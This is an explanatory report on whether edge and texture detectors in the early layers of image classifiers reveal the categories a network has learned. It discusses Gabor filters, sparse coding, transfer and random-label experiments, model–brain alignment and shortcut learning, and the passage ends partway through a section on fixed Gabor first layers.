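# Do edge and texture detectors in early layers show what high-level categories a deep network has learned?

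## What do early layers detect, and what is the disagreement about?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as cat, truck or airport. This report concerns classifiers that are deep neural networks, which pass the picture through a series of layers and learn from labelled examples what each layer should compute. The first few layers, closest to the raw image, usually come to respond to edges, colour contrasts and simple repeating textures. Researchers have long cited this fact when describing what such networks learn, but they disagree about how much it shows. Some hold that detectors for these patterns appear in nearly every vision network, whatever its training, so finding them reveals nothing about the complex categories the network has learned. Others reply that a network builds complex categories out of simple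 patterns, so the simple patterns matter.

The disagreement developed around convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Transformers, which were first developed for language, took over in 2021, according to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025). Convolutional networks are still the easiest place to see what an early layer does.

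### From pixels to class scores

A colour picture reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Li and colleagues use a small example of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights, say 5 pixels by 5 and three colours deep, or 75 weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. For example, a filter might have positive weights down its left side and matching negative weights down its right. The two sides cancel over a blank sky, but the sum is large where a white wall on the left meets a dark door on the right, so the filter detects vertical edges.

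The network slides the filter across the picture and repeats the calculation at every position. A filter 5 pixels wide fits into 28 positions along a 32-pixel row, so the result is a 28-by-28 grid of numbers, the filter's activation map. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map. A simple rule then sets every negative number to zero. Trivial as this looks, the network needs some such kink between layers, because a stack of plain weighted sums would collapse into one weighted sum. (A "unit", from here on, is one filter together with its map.)

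The second layer applies its filters to the maps produced by the first. If the first layer has six filters, each second-layer filter spans all six maps, and its weights determine how much each first-layer pattern counts at each spot. A filter that gives weight to a vertical edge in one place and a horizontal edge just beside it will respond to a corner. Many networks also shrink the maps between layers, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each 2-by-2 block, which makes the response less sensitive to small shifts. The last layers combine the resulting maps into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. An algorithm sets the weights during training by comparing the scores with the correct labels and slightly adjusting every weight, from the first layer to the last, in the direction that reduces the error.

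A unit's receptive field is the region of the picture that can affect it, and it grows with depth. With filters K pixels wide and no shrinking of the maps between layers, a unit in layer L has a receptive field 1 + L × (K − 1) pixels across. Three layers of 3-pixel filters therefore cover 7 pixels, and a network would need 112 such layers to span a picture 224 pixels wide, which is a good reason to shrink the maps along the way. The first-layer filters of AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the dominance of this design, are 11 pixels wide and cover about a quarter of one per cent of a 224-pixel picture's area. This small window accounts for part of what people find in first layers, because no training could make a first-layer unit detect a whole dog unless the dog fit inside the window.

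### The Gabor filter

Many first-layer filters come close to a shape that engineers knew well before deep networks learned it. A Gabor filter is a striped patch that fades at its borders, and it responds to an edge or stripe of one orientation and width. Its value at a point (x, y), measured from the centre of the patch, is

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / (2σ²)) × cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

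The cosine produces the stripes, and the exponential is a bell-shaped window that makes them fade. The wavelength λ is the distance between light stripes, and the angle θ rotates the whole pattern. The phase φ slides the stripes under the window. When φ is zero, a light stripe sits in the middle and the filter responds best to a thin line. A quarter of a cycle later, one side is light and the other dark, so the filter responds best to an edge. The width σ sets the size of the window, and γ sets its proportions, where values below one stretch it along the stripes.

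MIT's *Filter Banks*, a textbook chapter on image analysis, explains the trade-off in choosing σ. A wide window measures the spacing and direction of stripes precisely but their location only vaguely, and a narrow window does the opposite. The Gabor function achieves the best possible joint precision. The chapter also notes that some cells in the visual cortex of mammals have receptive fields of much the same shape. The next section discusses why training leads so many networks to this pattern.

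### The first layers of InceptionV1

InceptionV1, built by Google researchers in 2014, is a good network to study because people have examined its early units one by one. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, many of which show dogs. Its first five layers contain 1,056 units.

Most units in InceptionV1's first layer are either Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors, which respond where one colour gives way to a roughly opposite one. Both kinds are more smudged and irregular than those in other networks. The most likely explanation is that the training signal, which travels backwards from the class scores, reached the first layer only weakly, as InceptionV1 predates several techniques that now make deep networks easier to train. But this is a guess, and no one has a way to confirm it. Despite this irregularity, the Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs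 that differ only in having light and dark exchanged.

The second layer uses those pairs. Its filters cover a single position, so they can only mix first-layer maps, and many of them add together Gabor filters of similar orientation along with their negatives. The resulting unit responds to an edge at a given angle regardless of the edge's exact position or which side is darker. MIT's chapter includes a hand-built version of this unit, which squares the outputs of two Gabor filters a quarter-cycle apart and adds them. The sum marks the outline of a square equally well whether the square is lighter or darker than its background.

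In the third layer, the filters are 3 positions wide and can detect spatial arrangements of edges. About a quarter of the units respond to a single longer line. Others detect tiny curves and corners, and one detects a very small circle. Texture detectors become common at this depth. Some respond to cross-hatching and others to fine or coarse patterns. A handful respond to one texture on one side of their receptive field and a different texture on the other.

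From the fourth layer on, the word "early" fits less well. The fourth layer has units for small circles and for the absence of colour, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* counts fifteen units there that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, a feature its authors had not expected to find. The fifth layer has plain colour detectors, detectors for the boundaries of objects, crude detectors for heads, and units that respond to fur parting in a particular direction, probably because the training images include so many dogs. People made these groupings by inspecting images and weights, and some are labels of convenience, but the general progression from edges to lines to textures and fragments of shape is clear.

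### The familiar story and the two arguments

The usual textbook account of deep learning extends that drift to the end of the network. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, illustrates it with a classifier of cats, dogs and cows. The first layers detect colours and textures. Intermediate layers combine these into body parts, such as eyes and ears, and complex textures, such as fur. The final layer combines the parts into animals. The intermediate concepts are emergent in the sense that no one builds them in or labels them in the training data.

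Räz, a philosopher of science, uses an undemanding notion of a concept, on which having a concept means having certain abilities. Even so, he finds the account of the upper layers difficult to verify. The usual methods use examples to identify what a unit detects, and a set of examples fits more than one description. Where a person sees an aeroplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The problem is milder in the first layer, where a researcher can tell what a filter detects by looking at its weights. The account is therefore best supported for the early layers, which are furthest from the categories.

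Sceptics argue that early features are too common to show which categories a network has learned. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski et al., 2014) described first-layer Gabor filters and colour blobs as general, since they appear not to belong to any particular dataset or task. If a network trained on dogs and a network trained on airports both have them, finding them does not help a person tell the two networks apart. A forum post, *Results don’t discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, makes a related complaint about interpretation methods. It argues that researchers have interpreted circuits (groups of units and the weights between them) mainly where these are small and simple, such as edge detectors, and that the approach "falls apart quickly" in the later layers of vision networks.

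The opposing argument is that later layers have only the early layers' output to work with. In a network like InceptionV1, every class score is computed from early activation maps, and later layers can't recover what the early layers discard. Training also shapes early units through their effect on later layers, so an edge detector exists because later units use it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* remarks that it is easy to imagine how edge detectors combine into curve detectors, and easy to guess how the rest of the network uses curves. On this view, someone who wants to know how a network represents "dog" should start with the early detectors and trace their connections to later layers. Researchers have done this for curves and for a few whole objects, as a later section describes.

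The two arguments do not contradict each other. A network can build its high-level categories from edge and texture detectors even if those detectors don't show which categories it has learned. Similarly, every English novel is made entirely of the same 26 letters, so a reader can't identify a particular novel from the alphabet alone.

### How edge detectors became evidence for human concepts

People have drawn a larger conclusion from edge detectors than either argument supports. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reconstructs their reasoning in four steps. Networks can now do tasks that only humans could do before. Humans do those tasks with concepts, for instance by seeing a picture as made up of objects. So networks must have developed the same concepts. These concepts must be located in the network's weights, units or layers. Freiesleben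 then lists what researchers found when they looked for support. The list starts with edge detectors in early layers that closely resemble, or even match, the ones engineers had designed, and later includes units that respond to wheels or grass.

The third step is the weak one, because a task may have more than one solution. Freiesleben imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could rely on overall shape, which defines the two classes; on cues that people also use, such as pleats and shoelaces; on a fine texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore; or on accidents of the dataset, such as the background. All four strategies could start from the same edge and colour detectors, so a match with human engineering in layer one is little evidence of which one a network uses. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that no human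 uses. He cites transfer, the reuse of trained layers for a new task, as a sign that the features capture robust patterns and are not all accidents of one dataset. As counterevidence, he cites pictures with faint added noise that people do not notice but that can change a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

He also proposes a test for whether part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or altering it must change the role the concept plays in the network's predictions. A good edge detector may well pass this test, but only for the concept of an edge.

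### Three questions

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three questions that need different evidence.

If early layers show which categories a network learned, an observer should be able to use them to tell a network trained on dog breeds from one trained on buildings. The sceptical argument that they can't looks sound if the observer knows only that edge detectors are present. It is less obviously sound if the observer can also use finer details, such as the exact mix of filters, or slightly deeper layers, since InceptionV1's fifth layer contains fur detectors.

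*Are the categories like human ones?* A network could pass the first test and fail this one. Freiesleben mentions classifiers that separate huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An observer might know that such a network has "husky" and "wolf" classes and still be wrong about what makes it label an image "wolf". To find out what the label depends on, someone has to change the snow or the animal and see whether the label changes.

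*Can categories be built from simple patterns at all?* This question concerns mechanism, and the case for early features is strongest here. But answering yes does not answer the other two questions, because the same edges can form part of a detector for a wolf's ear or for snow-covered branches.

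## Why do nearly all vision networks learn edge and colour detectors?

A first-layer filter covers only a few pixels, and at that scale photographs of dogs look much like photographs of airports. Both consist mostly of smooth areas, with an occasional boundary where the brightness or colour changes. Researchers therefore usually explain why first layers are similar by the statistics of images, and hardly at all by the categories.

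### Correlated pixels and waves

Two neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. Suppose that each varies around its average with a variance of 1, and that the correlation between them is 0.9. If their sum and difference are each divided by √2, which keeps the total variance at 2, the sum has a variance of 1.9 and the difference has a variance of 0.1. The brightness they share therefore accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the pair. The red and green values of a pixel also tend to rise and fall together, so the same arithmetic separates them naturally into overall brightness and a red–green contrast, which is roughly what a colour-contrast detector computes.

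Principal component analysis extends this to a whole patch. It finds the pattern of weights whose output varies most from patch to patch, then the one whose output varies most among those at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many patterns as pixels.

In photographs, the patterns come out as waves. The reason is that a large collection of photographs has about the same statistics everywhere in the frame, a property known as stationarity. The covariance between two pixels depends on how far apart they are and in which direction, but not on where the pair sits. Along a single row, write c(n − m) for the covariance between pixels n and m. Applying these covariances to a wave of frequency k gives

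Σₘ c(n − m) e^(ikm) = e^(ikn) × Σ_d c(d) e^(−ikd)

The right-hand side is the same wave multiplied by a number that does not depend on the position n. The equation is exact if the row wraps around at its ends and a good approximation if the row is long. A principal component is a pattern that the covariances rescale without changing its shape, so the wave is a principal component, and the multiplier is its variance, or power. In photographs, power falls as frequency rises, so the first components are broad, smooth waves.

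*Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) shows the principal components of 8-by-8-pixel patches from natural scenes. The components spread across the whole patch, and the great majority look nothing like the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex. Its companion paper, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties*, reports that the components look identical when the patches come from noise with the same power at each frequency as natural scenes but with the waves shifted at random. Since such noise contains no edges, principal components can't by themselves explain why edge detectors appear.

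A sharp edge is a sum of many waves whose phases line up at one place. Correlations between pairs of pixels measure the strength of each wave but not this alignment. Olshausen and Field demonstrated this with a picture of squiggly lines. They generated a new picture with similar statistics for all pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, and it contained no lines. When they instead matched the joint statistics of 3-by-3 blocks of pixels, the lines reappeared.

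### Sparse coding

Any one patch of a photograph contains few edges, though edges can occur at many positions and angles. A large vocabulary of edge patterns could therefore describe each patch with only a few entries. Olshausen and Field turned this idea into an objective that an algorithm can minimise. They modelled an image I(x, y) as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ(x, y), called basis functions. The basis functions stay the same for all images, and the weights, or coefficients aᵢ, differ from image to image. The algorithm looks for the values that minimise

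E = Σ over x, y of [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σᵢ)

The first term is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, summed over all pixels. It penalises lost information. If it were the only term, any complete set of patterns, including waves or single pixels, would minimise it.

The second term penalizes each nonzero coefficient. The constant λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparseness. Dividing by σᵢ, the typical size of coefficient i, puts the coefficients on a common scale. Without this, the algorithm could lower the penalty by shrinking every coefficient and enlarging the basis functions to compensate. The function S sets the shape of the penalty. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²), with similar results.

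S favours sparse descriptions because its penalty is lower when the activity is concentrated in fewer coefficients. For example, two coefficients of 1 and 1 have almost the same sum of squares as two coefficients of 1.41 and 0. With S = log(1 + x²) and σ set to 1, the total penalty is 1.39 for the first pair and 1.10 for the second.

Full-width waves are therefore inefficient, because representing an image patch with one edge takes many of them in careful alignment. Single pixels are also inefficient, because it takes a whole row of them to cover the edge. A short striped pattern at the right place and angle can represent most of the edge by itself.

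The algorithm adjusts the coefficients for each patch until E stops falling, then slightly changes the basis functions to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches, and repeats. Olshausen and Field started with 192 random basis functions and presented about 400,000 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Nearly all the functions became local, oriented and tuned to a narrow range of stripe widths. On average they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide and responded to a range of 1.1 octaves in spatial frequency. For simple cells, the edge-sensitive cells of the primary visual cortex, the figures are about 2 and 1.5, so the match is reasonable but not exact.

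Olshausen and Field's tests on artificial images show that the penalty does not produce edges regardless of the input. The algorithm learned single pixels from images made of a few scattered bright pixels, gratings from images made of a few full-width gratings, and Gabor functions from images made of Gabor functions. The edges in the main experiment therefore came from the photographs, and no label or task was involved.

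### From image statistics to trained networks

Sparse coding shows that edge patterns describe photographs efficiently, but it does not prove that training a classifier must produce them, because an ordinary classifier has no sparseness penalty. More recent mathematical work studies conditions closer to how people train networks.

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, gave each training image a random label. A large network can memorise these labels, but they contain no categories to learn. The researchers proved that the first-layer filters still come to reflect the images. If the inputs follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and the initial weights favour no direction, the covariance of the trained filters has the same principal components as the covariance of the data. The proof uses symmetry. Since neither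 the initial weights nor the random labels favour any direction, any preferred direction in the trained filters must come from the data. The result holds for any architecture, number of classes or learning rate.

Real photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so Maennel and colleagues also measured the alignment in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel colour images in ten classes. The filters stayed close to the principal components of the image patches throughout training, with both real and random labels. Their intuition for real labels is that a 3-by-3 patch is nearly independent of what the whole picture shows.

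However, the alignment is a property of a population of filters and is hard to see in any single one. The researchers made it visible by pooling the first layers of 70 networks, with 64 filters each. Covariance is also a pairwise statistic, so it has the limitation that Olshausen and Field identified. The theorem explains why first layers share a similar mix of coarse and fine patterns, but not why a particular filter is a neat patch of stripes.

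A second proof concerns contrastive learning, a way of training networks without labels. It alters a copy of each image, for example by cropping or blurring it, and trains the network to give similar outputs for the two versions and dissimilar outputs for different images. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) proves that, for a simplified loss and a set of simple alterations, a small network whose first-layer filters are waves can achieve the best possible loss. The rest of the network measures each wave's average strength across the image and divides it by that wave's usual power. Shifting an image moves its waves but doesn't change their strength, so the two versions get the same output. The division gives every output the same variance, which spreads the outputs for different images apart.

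The proof requires little beyond stationary statistics, so it covers noise as well as photographs. When the alterations are harder to undo, the best filters are still waves, and the dataset's power spectrum determines which frequencies the network should use. The networks that Torralba and Weiss trained in the ordinary way did learn waves. Their network averages over the whole image straight after the first layer, which discards position much earlier than a deep classifier does. This is probably why its filters do not fade at the borders as Gabor filters do.

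*Pre-Warm* (2026) tests these ideas in practice by comparing ways of setting first-layer filters before training. Filters built from the principal components of image patches gave significant gains on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Filters copied from randomly chosen patches gave none, so the gains came from the statistical summary rather than from image content alone. On two sets of digit images, averages of clusters of similar patches helped significantly, but principal components did not. Digits consist of strokes, so the best starting filters seem to depend on the kind of image, if not on the categories.

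### Changing the task

If image statistics account for early layers, changing the categories should have little effect on them. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* tested this by randomly dividing ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. The researchers trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new upper layers to classify B. If the new network classified B as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers counted as general, at least for those two tasks.

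Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly. Layer three caused a slight drop in accuracy, and layers four to seven a larger one. As a control, the researchers also copied layers from the B network, froze them and retrained the upper layers on B again. Accuracy still fell when they cut the network in the middle, especially at layers four and five, although the task had not changed. Units in neighbouring layers had adapted to one another during training, and retraining the upper layers did not restore that fit. This accounts for most of the transfer loss at layers three to five. Specialisation for the original categories is the main cause only at layers six and seven.

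Classifying one random half of ImageNet is similar to classifying the other, since each contains six or seven kinds of cat. So the researchers also separated 551 classes of man-made things from 449 classes of natural things, and features transferred less well between these. Even then, both halves were photographs from the same collection. The experiment also measures only how useful features are for the other task, so two first layers could differ in detail and still serve it equally well, which matters for a later section on inferring a network's training from its weights.

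Training on random labels is a more drastic change of task. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16, a deep convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then retrained it on 25,000 other images. It learned the new labels faster than a network that started from scratch, whether those labels were real or random. Training tends to enlarge weights, which alone can speed up later learning, so the researchers scaled the weights back to their original size before the comparison. The pretrained network still learned faster, although its final accuracy on real labels was lower.

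They also reproduced the benefit without random-label training, by building filters for a small network with three convolutional layers directly from the covariance of each layer's input. After 100 steps of training on real labels, test accuracy was 31 per cent with an ordinary random start, 33 per cent with one constructed layer, 37 per cent with two and 40 per cent with all three. By 1,000 steps, the gap between the random start and three constructed layers had narrowed to 53 against 56 per cent. Much of what early layers gain from training is therefore available from unlabelled images.

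In some set-ups, however, the random-label training slowed later learning. With a different scale of initial weights and a different number of random classes, many units output only zeros once the researchers switched to new images. Such units contribute nothing and receive no training signal, so the network lost part of its capacity. This happened mostly in the later layers, which had specialised in the memorised labels, and wider layers reduced the harm. The earlier layers still benefited from the random-label training, but measuring only how fast the whole network learned would miss this because of the harm to the later layers.

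### Learning from a single image

Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, kept the amount of training constant but removed almost all variety from the images. They cropped, rescaled, rotated and recoloured one large, crowded picture to make more than a million training images. They then trained AlexNet on these images without labels, using three methods. One method, RotNet, trains a network to predict which way up an image is. Another, BiGAN, trains a network alongside a second one that generates images.

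Linear probes test what each layer has learned. They are simple classifiers trained on one layer's activations while the layer itself stays fixed. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images that the probes classified correctly. "Labels" means ordinary supervised training.

| Training method | Source images | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
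| Labels | 1,281,167 | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| RotNet | 1,281,167 | 18.8 | 31.7 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |
| RotNet | 1 | 19.9 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 27.6 | 21.9 |
| BiGAN | 1,281,167 | 17.7 | 24.5 | 31.0 | 29.9 | 28.0 |
| BiGAN | 1 | 20.4 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 28.4 | 16.0 |
| None (random weights) | 0 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |

Training on a single picture produced first-layer features as good as those learned from 1.28 million labelled photographs. By the fifth layer, the single-picture features were far worse, and with BiGAN they were barely better than random weights. Asano and colleagues say the result holds for the first few layers. That overstates the ImageNet results for these two methods, since training with labels already leads by more than five points at layer two. The claim fits CIFAR-10 better, where a BiGAN trained on one image scored 72.3 per cent at layer two, against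 70.1 for full supervision.

The alterations to the image accounted for much of the improvement over random weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained on one image without them scored 57.9 per cent at the first layer, almost the same as the 57.8 per cent for random weights. Rescaled crops alone raised the score to 67.9 per cent. Training a first layer requires edges and textures at many sizes and in many colours, and one picture can supply them if an algorithm cuts it up in enough ways.

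### The limits of "nearly all"

These results concern fairly standard networks trained on photographs, where the familiar filters are still easy to find. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that the first layer of ResNet-34, a widely used deeper network, contains the expected mixture of Gabor-like edge detectors and filters split between two nearly complementary colours.

However, a filter must be wide enough to fit stripes that fade at the borders if it is to look like a Gabor filter. VGG16's first-layer filters are only 3 pixels wide, compared with 11 in AlexNet, so they have little room for this pattern.

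Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that no first-layer unit can detect edges in general. They define an edge as a patch whose two halves differ clearly in at least two of the three colour channels, in either direction, and ask whether one unit can separate such patches from random noise. If a unit's weighted sum is high when the left half is light and the right half dark, the sum for the reverse edge is equally far below zero. Noise falls in between, so no single threshold can put both kinds of edge on one side and the noise on the other. The same problem arises with colours, because a difference in red can cancel a difference in green.

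A single unit trained on this task stayed at chance, with 50 per cent accuracy after 1,000 updates. A small network with three filters in a hidden layer reached 99.9 per cent. In a trained VGG-16, the first-layer unit that best separated edges from noise scored about 56 per cent at most angles, and the best second-layer unit scored about 60. The best third-layer units scored between 87 and 98 per cent, depending on the angle.

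This is consistent with the finding that first layers contain edge filters. A Gabor filter responds to an edge with a particular light side and a particular combination of colours, and it misses or responds negatively to other edges. Detecting an edge regardless of those details takes a further layer, like the second layer of InceptionV1. So even edge detection, the simplest concept commonly attributed to early layers, depends partly on combining simpler filters.

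### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

The early filters of trained networks resemble simple cells, but a network may not need training to resemble the early visual cortex. Several groups have reported that networks with random weights match it as well as trained ones do. If so, the resemblance would come from the architecture and the images, and learning would add little.

These studies mostly use representational similarity analysis. Researchers show pictures to people in a brain scanner and record the response in small cubes of tissue called voxels. For every pair of pictures, they calculate how different the two response patterns are. They do the same with the activations of a network layer, then correlate the two lists of differences. A high correlation means that pictures that produce similar responses in the brain area also tend to produce similar activations in the layer.

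*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) applied this to small networks with three convolutional layers, using three people's responses to 720 photographs. For the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process visual input, untrained networks scored 0.053 and networks trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images scored 0.022. A follow-up, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026), found that the score dropped from 0.102 to 0.011 after one pass through the training images. Scores are not comparable across the two studies, which chose layers differently. Leutenegger later withdrew the follow-up's central claim, that some learning rules preserve the match better than others, after finding a software defect.

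The same author then objected that the networks had learned from images 32 pixels wide but were compared with the brain using images 224 pixels wide. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026), the untrained network's lead was 0.030 at 224 pixels and disappeared at 32. A ResNet-50 and a transformer that had both learned from 224-pixel images also matched V1 best at low resolution, so the mismatch between training and test sizes does not seem to explain the result. Training consistently improved the match in the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a higher area that responds to objects, where the trained network led by 0.012 at 32 pixels and 0.011 at 224.

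By November 2026 another explanation had replaced the one based on resolution. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, traces the untrained network's lead to how researchers normalise the scanner data. Each voxel has its own average level of response. If researchers do not subtract it, the response patterns for all pictures share a common profile. The calculated difference between two pictures then depends largely on how strongly V1 responded to each, which depends on the pictures' contrast. The untrained network's differences also depend heavily on overall response strength, more than the trained network's do. Its list of differences therefore correlates with V1's, even though it matches V1's responses to individual pictures no better than the trained network does.

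Several results support this account. Subtracting the common profile reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. The dependence on resolution also nearly disappeared when Leutenegger put the network's units on a common scale. In a second dataset with eight people, the trained network was ahead under the standard normalisation. Leutenegger predicted that leaving the common profile in would reverse this, and it did, giving the untrained network a lead of 0.116 in all eight people. Removing the effect of response strength from both lists eliminated that lead.

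A different method avoids the problem because it fits each voxel's average level separately. It uses the network's activations to predict each voxel's response directly, and by this method the trained network did better than the untrained one in both datasets. In the first dataset, however, the untrained network still did slightly better under another measure of difference that the normalisation does not affect, and Leutenegger has no explanation for this.

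The case that training harms the match to V1 is therefore weak, but the study doesn't establish that trained edge detectors closely reproduce V1 either. A description of each picture using only its local brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any network in the study. In the second dataset, this description scored 0.417 on average, compared with 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one.

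The benefit of training was more consistent in object-selective cortex. The small trained network scored higher in all 36 variants of the analysis in the first dataset, although the difference exceeded statistical uncertainty in only 20 of them. It also scored higher in all eight people in the second dataset. Larger networks trained on ImageNet gave less consistent results there. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), which compared many vision models, found a similar division between what networks share before and after training. Untrained networks had far more in common with one another than chance would produce, but what they shared differed strongly from what trained networks learn and showed no comparable relationship to activity in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, where monkeys' brains represent whole objects.

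## What does finding edge detectors tell us about one network's categories?

Suppose someone finds edge detectors in the first layer of a trained classifier and wants to know whether its "dog" category resembles the human one. The main alternative is that the network relies on shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but aren't what people mean by the category, such as snow in the background of wolf photos. Nearly every network trained on photographs has edge detectors, so finding them seems to provide little evidence about which explanation is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can be used to quantify that evidence.

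### The likelihood ratio

Let H be the hypothesis that the network's categories are human-like, S the hypothesis that it relies on shortcuts, and E the observation that it has edge detectors. Then

P(H | E) / P(S | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | S)] × [P(H) / P(S)]

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. The left-hand side is the odds of H against S after the observation, and the last ratio is the odds before it. The observation enters only through the ratio in the middle. This is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observation is under H than under S. When it equals 1, the odds do not move.

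Suppose, using invented numbers, that 98 per cent of networks with human-like categories have edge detectors, as do 97 per cent of networks that rely on shortcuts. The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.97, or about 1.01, so finding edge detectors should raise someone's confidence that a network's categories are human-like from 50 per cent to about 50.3 per cent. If another feature occurred in 60 per cent of the human-like networks and 20 per cent of the others, its likelihood ratio would be 3, and finding it should raise that confidence from 50 to 75 per cent.

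With these figures, finding no edge detectors in the first layer would be stronger evidence than finding them. The chance of finding none would be 2 per cent if the network's categories were human-like and 3 per cent if they were not, so confidence in human-like categories would fall from 50 to 40 per cent. But only one network in forty would lack edge detectors.

A first layer may contain dozens of edge detectors, but they are not independent evidence, because they all come from training on the same photographs. After seeing a few, an observer should expect more under either hypothesis. Forty independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.01, would raise confidence from 50 to 60 per cent, but forty edge detectors would raise it by less.

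The likelihood ratio also depends on the hypotheses being compared. Random weights rarely form neat stripes, so a layer full of edge detectors is excellent evidence that the network has been trained. But it is poor evidence about what the network's categories are like.

### What the argument does not show

A feature can be necessary and still be nearly useless as evidence. Suppose no network could recognise dogs by shape without edge detectors. The probability of finding edge detectors in a network that recognises dogs by shape, P(E | H), would then be 1. But the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H), would stay close to 1 as long as networks relying on shortcuts had edge detectors as well.

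The ratio of 1.01 applies only to the presence of edge detectors. Finer details of the filters could have ratios far from 1 if they vary with what a network has learned.

The argument also needs real evidence to replace the invented figure of 97 per cent. If networks that rely on shortcuts seldom had edge detectors, finding edge detectors would be good evidence that a network does not rely on shortcuts. The random-label experiments are relevant because first-layer filters came to reflect the statistics of the images even though the labels were meaningless. A more direct approach is to deliberately make a network rely on a shortcut.

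### Classifying by a noise mask or a single pixel

*Hiding a plane with a pixel* (Malhotra, Evans and Bowers, 2020) opens with the resemblance between early network filters and cells in the early visual cortex. This resemblance had encouraged the belief that convolutional networks capture something basic about human vision. People recognise objects mainly by shape, so the researchers asked whether networks also favour shape when another cue predicts the category just as well.

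They enlarged the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 to 224 by 224 pixels and added such cues to them. In one version, they turned between 3 and 6 per cent of the pixels black or white at random, with a different percentage for each class. In another, they added a random value to every pixel, and the average of these values depended on the class. The most extreme version changed only one of an image's 50,176 pixels. The position and colour of that pixel varied slightly from image to image around values typical of the class.

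The researchers took VGG-16 and ResNet-101, both already trained on ImageNet, and trained them further on the altered images. Both networks were almost perfectly accurate on test images with the same cues, but their accuracy fell nearly to chance (10 per cent for ten classes) when the researchers removed the cues.

They also swapped the cues, so that a picture of a plane might carry the cue for horses. Accuracy then fell to chance or below for the black and white pixels and for the single pixel. A network that guessed at random would be right one time in ten, so one that does worse must be choosing the wrong class because of the cue. In an earlier version of the study, *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) gave every image in a class exactly the same mask, and swapping the masks reduced accuracy to zero.

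Two results didn't fit the pattern. Without the single pixel, ResNet-101 did somewhat better than VGG-16, so it may still have made some use of the rest of the image. With the added random values, the networks did worse on clean images than on images with the wrong cue, as if they needed some noise.

The network came to depend on the pixel even when it had first learned to classify ordinary images. The researchers trained VGG-16 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images until it reached nearly 90 per cent accuracy, then continued with images that contained the predictive pixel. Afterwards, its accuracy was zero when the pixels were swapped and close to chance when there were none. In another experiment, only three of the ten classes had a predictive pixel. The network classified the other seven with nearly 90 per cent accuracy, but still depended on the pixel for those three. Standard techniques for discouraging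 overfitting did not change the overall pattern.

These results suggest, but do not quite demonstrate, that a network can have ordinary early layers and very strange categories. The study pictures AlexNet's filters, not those of the networks trained on masks. VGG-16's first-layer filters are also too narrow to look much like Gabor filters. The networks started from ImageNet weights, and training changed those weights in very small steps, so the early filters probably survived, but Malhotra and colleagues do not report checking this.

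### Replacing the first layer with Gabor filters

In the second part of the study, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with 64 Gabor filters that training could not change. The filters covered eight orientations, four phases and two proportions. The researchers varied the wavelength from 3 to 8 pixels and tried three bandwidths from the range found in macaque visual cortex. They used greyscale images at the original size of 32 pixels.

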